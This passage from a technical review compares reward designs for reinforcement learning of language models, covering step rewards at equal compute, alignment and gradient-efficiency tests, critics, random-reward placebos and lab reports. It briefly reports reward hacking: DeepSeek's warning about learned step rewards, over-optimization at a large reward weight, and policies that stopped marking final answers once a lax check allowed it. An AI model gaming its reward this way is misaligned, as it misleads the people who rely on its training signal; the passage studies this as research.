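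PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, learns rewards for individual tokens without step labels. During training, its reward model learns from the results of checking whole responses. A token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under this model to its probability under a fixed reference model. Cui and colleagues report gains from these rewards. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, question whether comparisons of step rewards in general account for the resources those rewards use.

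### Step rewards at equal cost

Singh and colleagues trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in 1,668 runs. Before each study, they wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons, but they kept these plans in their own project files rather than a public registry. The control runs used GRPO with the check alone. Most tests of step rewards used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with numeric answers, and each update used eight responses to each of eight prompts.

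The main step reward estimates progress by sampling. The program cuts each response at five places and has the policy write four new continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach a correct answer estimates the chance of success at that point, and each segment gets the change in this estimate as extra credit. The change measures the policy's own progress. An ordinary policy gradient already rewards that progress on average, so the gain has to come mainly from less noise.

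On average, half of the response remains to be written after a cut. Five cuts with four continuations each therefore take about $5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 10$ times as many tokens as the original response, so continuations make up 10/11, or 91%, of all generated tokens. By the time each arm had generated 12.25 million tokens, the control had made 584 updates and the step-reward arm had made 50.

The choice of budget reversed the result. The table gives the accuracy of the step-reward arm minus that of the control, in percentage points.

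| Comparison | Four continuations per cut | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates | +1.5 | | |
| Equal generated tokens | −14.3 | −11.2 | −6.8 |
| Equal training time, ending when the step-reward run has used its tokens | −7.8 | −5.1 | −2.2 |
| Equal training time, ending when the control has used its tokens, with longer responses | −3.3 | | −1.1 |

The 14.3-point deficit comes from five seeds, and a repeat with twelve new seeds found 14.9 points. Smaller tests with three other Qwen models found deficits of 8 to 10 points at equal tokens. Comparing the runs at equal training time helps the step reward, because a computer can generate many continuations at once and never has to train on them. With the same number of tokens, the step-reward run took 0.14 hours and the control took 0.43. When both stopped after 0.14 hours, the control was still ahead in all twelve seeds.

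Using fewer continuations reduced the loss because the extra ones added little precision. Random variation among the four continuations accounted for only about 4% of the squared size of an update, so sampling more continuations could not remove the remaining noise, which came from elsewhere.

In the last row of the table, all arms had as much time as the control took to use up its tokens. The deficit with one continuation per cut was then uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +0.5. Singh and colleagues also tested variants that made more use of the samples. One, modelled on the published method VinePPO, took four updates from each batch and ended 1.1 points behind. Another trained on the continuations as well and ended 5.2 points behind, because processing them took most of its time. None of the four variants beat the check alone.

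### A reward that points the right way and still does harm

Developers would like to test a step reward without a full training run. One way is to see whether the update it produces points in the direction that would raise accuracy. If $c_{i,t}$ is the credit for token $t$ of response $i$, the update is

$$u = \sum_i \sum_t c_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

When training uses only the check, every token in a response gets the same credit, $c_{i,t} = A_i$. A step reward can vary the credit within a response, but part of its effect is equivalent to weighting whole responses differently.

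Suppose a response has two steps, and the step reward gives the first a credit of 0.8 and the second 0.2. That is the same as giving both steps 0.5, then adding 0.3 to the first and taking 0.3 from the second. A developer could produce the shared 0.5 by reweighting the whole response, without paying for any continuations. Only the difference between the steps is new. (The split is this simple if the two steps' gradients have the same length and are at right angles. In general, the researchers find the new part by projection.)

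Singh and colleagues therefore compare only the parts of two updates that no reweighting of whole responses can produce, one from the step reward and one from an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy:

$$\text{alignment} = \cos\left(u_\perp,\, h_\perp\right)$$

Here $u_\perp$ is the new part of the step reward's update, and $h_\perp$ is the same part of the independent estimate. An alignment of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The step reward had a mean alignment of 0.84. When the researchers shuffled its credits within each response, the alignment was −0.01, so treating steps differently is not enough to produce the high value. An imitation of PRIME also scored −0.01, but it used the current policy in place of PRIME's separately trained reward model, so the result is little evidence about PRIME itself.

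Despite the good alignment, adding the step reward didn't improve training. In a separate study with a higher learning rate and 32 updates per run, small weights on the step reward gave accuracy within 3 points of the check alone. A large weight of 5 made accuracy 12.4 points worse. With that weight, alignment stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 throughout training while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

This is possible because alignment describes the direction of a very small step from the current policy. Real updates are larger, and the cosine does not measure their size. With the large weight, the policy drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point in KL divergence, and its outputs became much more random, which the researchers consider consistent with over-optimization. The reward's design may have contributed, because the step credits in this study averaged zero within each response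 and, at a weight of 5, could largely obscure the information about whether the response was right.

A second test, called gradient efficiency, also takes noise into account:

$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,\langle u, h\rangle\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the update moves in the direction $h$ that raises accuracy, and the denominator measures the update's total size, including noise. The reward with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as the check alone per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. This test correctly predicted that one continuation would beat two and that two would beat four. But when the researchers used it to forecast accuracy, the forecasts were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for every reward they tried, so a developer looking for a gain of one or two points can't rely on it.

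### Critics for steps and for prompts

A learned critic avoids the computation needed to generate continuations. Singh and colleagues trained a linear critic to predict the chance of success from the policy's internal activations, and refitted it on earlier responses at every update. In one version, they rewarded each segment by the change in the predicted chance of success. In the other, they used the critic as a baseline, subtracting its prediction at the start of the segment from the final result.

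Over 24 seeds at equal tokens, rewarding the change scored 0.4 points lower than the check alone (95% confidence interval for the difference −1.2 to +0.3), and the baseline scored 0.7 points higher (+0.2 to +1.2), though its lead appeared only at the last evaluation. Fitting either critic added almost a quarter to the training time. At equal time, rewarding the change was 1.2 points behind the check alone, and the baseline was 0.7 points behind.

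These critics predicted poorly. At the start of training, their squared error was 0.057, while the true chance of success had a variance of 0.076 across the cuts, so they explained only about a quarter of the variation. Estimates from four sampled continuations had a squared error of 0.010 and explained about 87%. A large critic already trained on millions of checked responses, like the one in the ABC method described earlier, could predict better, but that training takes resources.

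The same kind of critic was more useful for choosing prompts. For each update, the program drew 24 candidate prompts, predicted how often the policy would solve each, and trained the policy on the six with predicted solve rates closest to 50%, plus two random ones. This improved accuracy by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 on Qwen3-0.6B at equal tokens, and by 0.5 and 1.0 at equal time. Random choice among the same 24 candidates gave no such gain. Four other models showed no significant benefit on the same problems. Since the check still supplies the whole reward, the policy can't increase its reward by exploiting the critic's errors.

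The experiments leave considerable room for better results in other settings. The matched-compute runs used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and those with step rewards used only Qwen models. At the usual limit of 380 tokens, 73% of the first responses were cut off, so the models in every arm spent part of their training learning to write shorter responses. With a limit of 768 tokens, the 14.3-point deficit shrank to 6.6 points. Longer solutions also make it harder to learn from outcomes alone which steps mattered, so step credit could become more valuable.

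However, with a fixed number of evenly spaced cuts, continuations use the same share of tokens regardless of response length, and long responses may need more cuts. The VinePPO paper reports that its original method, with nine continuations at every reasoning step, outperformed GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Its experiments used models already trained on the task and a different update rule, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

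### Placebos, tuned baselines and sharper checks

A reward that contains no information serves as the placebo in these experiments. In a 2025 paper on spurious rewards, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, but the gains did not carry over consistently to other model families. Clay and colleagues then tested how the result depends on the training prompts. With random rewards between 0 and 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained on 100 mathematics prompts. When it trained on 10,000 prompts from general conversations, it hardly improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

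The model OLMo 3 reacted quite differently. After 400 steps of random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 86% to about 32%, although its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions declined little. Clay and colleagues explain both results by arguing that random rewards mostly reinforce the answers a policy already gives most often, which helps only if those answers are right. This can't be the whole explanation, because a random reward falls below the group's average as often as above it and so discourages common answers as often as it reinforces them. Something else must favor the common answers, perhaps the limits on how far one update can change a token's probability.

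When a learned reward improves a Qwen model's mathematics, some of the gain may therefore be a placebo effect, especially if the study compares the trained policy only with its untrained version. HERO also helped OctoThinker, which is outside the Qwen family, so a pure placebo effect is less likely there. Training another arm on shuffled scores, the control that Gwak and Ritter suggest, would settle the question.

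The control arm also needs good settings. Singh and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate of the check-only arm on Qwen3-0.6B raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, which erased the advantage of choosing prompts with a critic. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the initial rate and decaying it to zero brought the control within half a point of the critic arm. Tuning the settings for a new reward but not for the control can easily produce a gain of this size.

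Small experiments can also show false gains. In the same project, an improvement on Qwen3-1.7B over six seeds did not appear in 18 new seeds. Separately, when the answer check accepted the last number in a response as the answer, some policies stopped marking their final answers as instructed. A stricter check prevented this drift without reducing accuracy.

Another possible control is a more informative check. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. In the comparison arm, declining also earned −1. When a group of sampled responses contains no right answers, the three-valued reward can still favour a response that declines, while the two-valued reward gives every response −1 and so produces no update.

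With Llama-3.1-8B and retrieved documents, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8%, averaged over four sets of questions, but right answers fell from 52.2% to 44.4%. The two-valued reward did better on accuracy, while the three-valued reward did far better if a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds.

### What laboratories report about their own training

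DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it difficult to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also warned that a learned step reward leads to reward hacking and needs retraining, which takes substantial resources. They considered such models useful for ranking finished responses but not worth the added computation in large-scale training. The report includes no figures for this comparison, but its conclusion agrees with what Singh and colleagues later measured on much smaller models.

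The technical reports of 2026 describe differing practices. GLM-5's developers combine rules with reward models, while Mellum 2's avoid reward models. These choices show what experienced teams consider workable, but they are poor evidence of what a learned reward contributes, because the finished systems also differ in their data, base models and training methods.

### Why the results conflict

In all of these studies, training on a learned reward alone was risky. The reward-model-only policy in the HERO experiments collapsed on hard-to-check problems, the policy that judged itself got worse, and the true reward in the experiments by Razin and colleagues eventually stalled or fell. The results are also consistent with the view that an imperfect but finer-grained signal is most useful early in training or on problems that the policy rarely solves.

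The sharpest conflict is between HERO's gains of several points and the failure of step rewards at equal compute. Much of it may come from the difference in how much compute the two methods use to get their rewards. HERO's reward model reads each finished response once, whereas the sampled continuations used for step rewards require ten times as many tokens as the response itself. Equalizing compute would shrink HERO's advantage somewhat, but much less than it shrinks the advantage of step rewards.

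The two rewards are also based on different information. AceMath-7B-RM was trained on many checked solutions before the experiment, while sampled continuations reflect only what the current policy can do. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and continuing from its partial solutions succeeds no more often, all 20 continuations of a response will fail about 82% of the time. The step reward then gives no credit to any step of that response. HERO still ranks such responses, though the ranking may be wrong.

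The studies also differed in how accurate the check was. Singh and colleagues used only numeric answers, which a program can verify almost perfectly, so a learned reward had few mistakes to correct. Tao and colleagues included problems on which the check's rules reject many right answers. In that setting, even training with the reward model alone beat training with the check on the easily checked tests.

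The remaining disagreement may come from how carefully each study set up its control. HERO's comparison has no shuffled scores and apparently no repeated training runs, while the matched-compute studies found that a better learning rate alone could add almost 2 points. None of these studies compared a reward model like HERO's with both a well-tuned check-only arm and a shuffled-score arm at the same computing budget. That experiment would separate the benefit of the reward model's information from the effects of extra updates, extra computation and an undertrained control.
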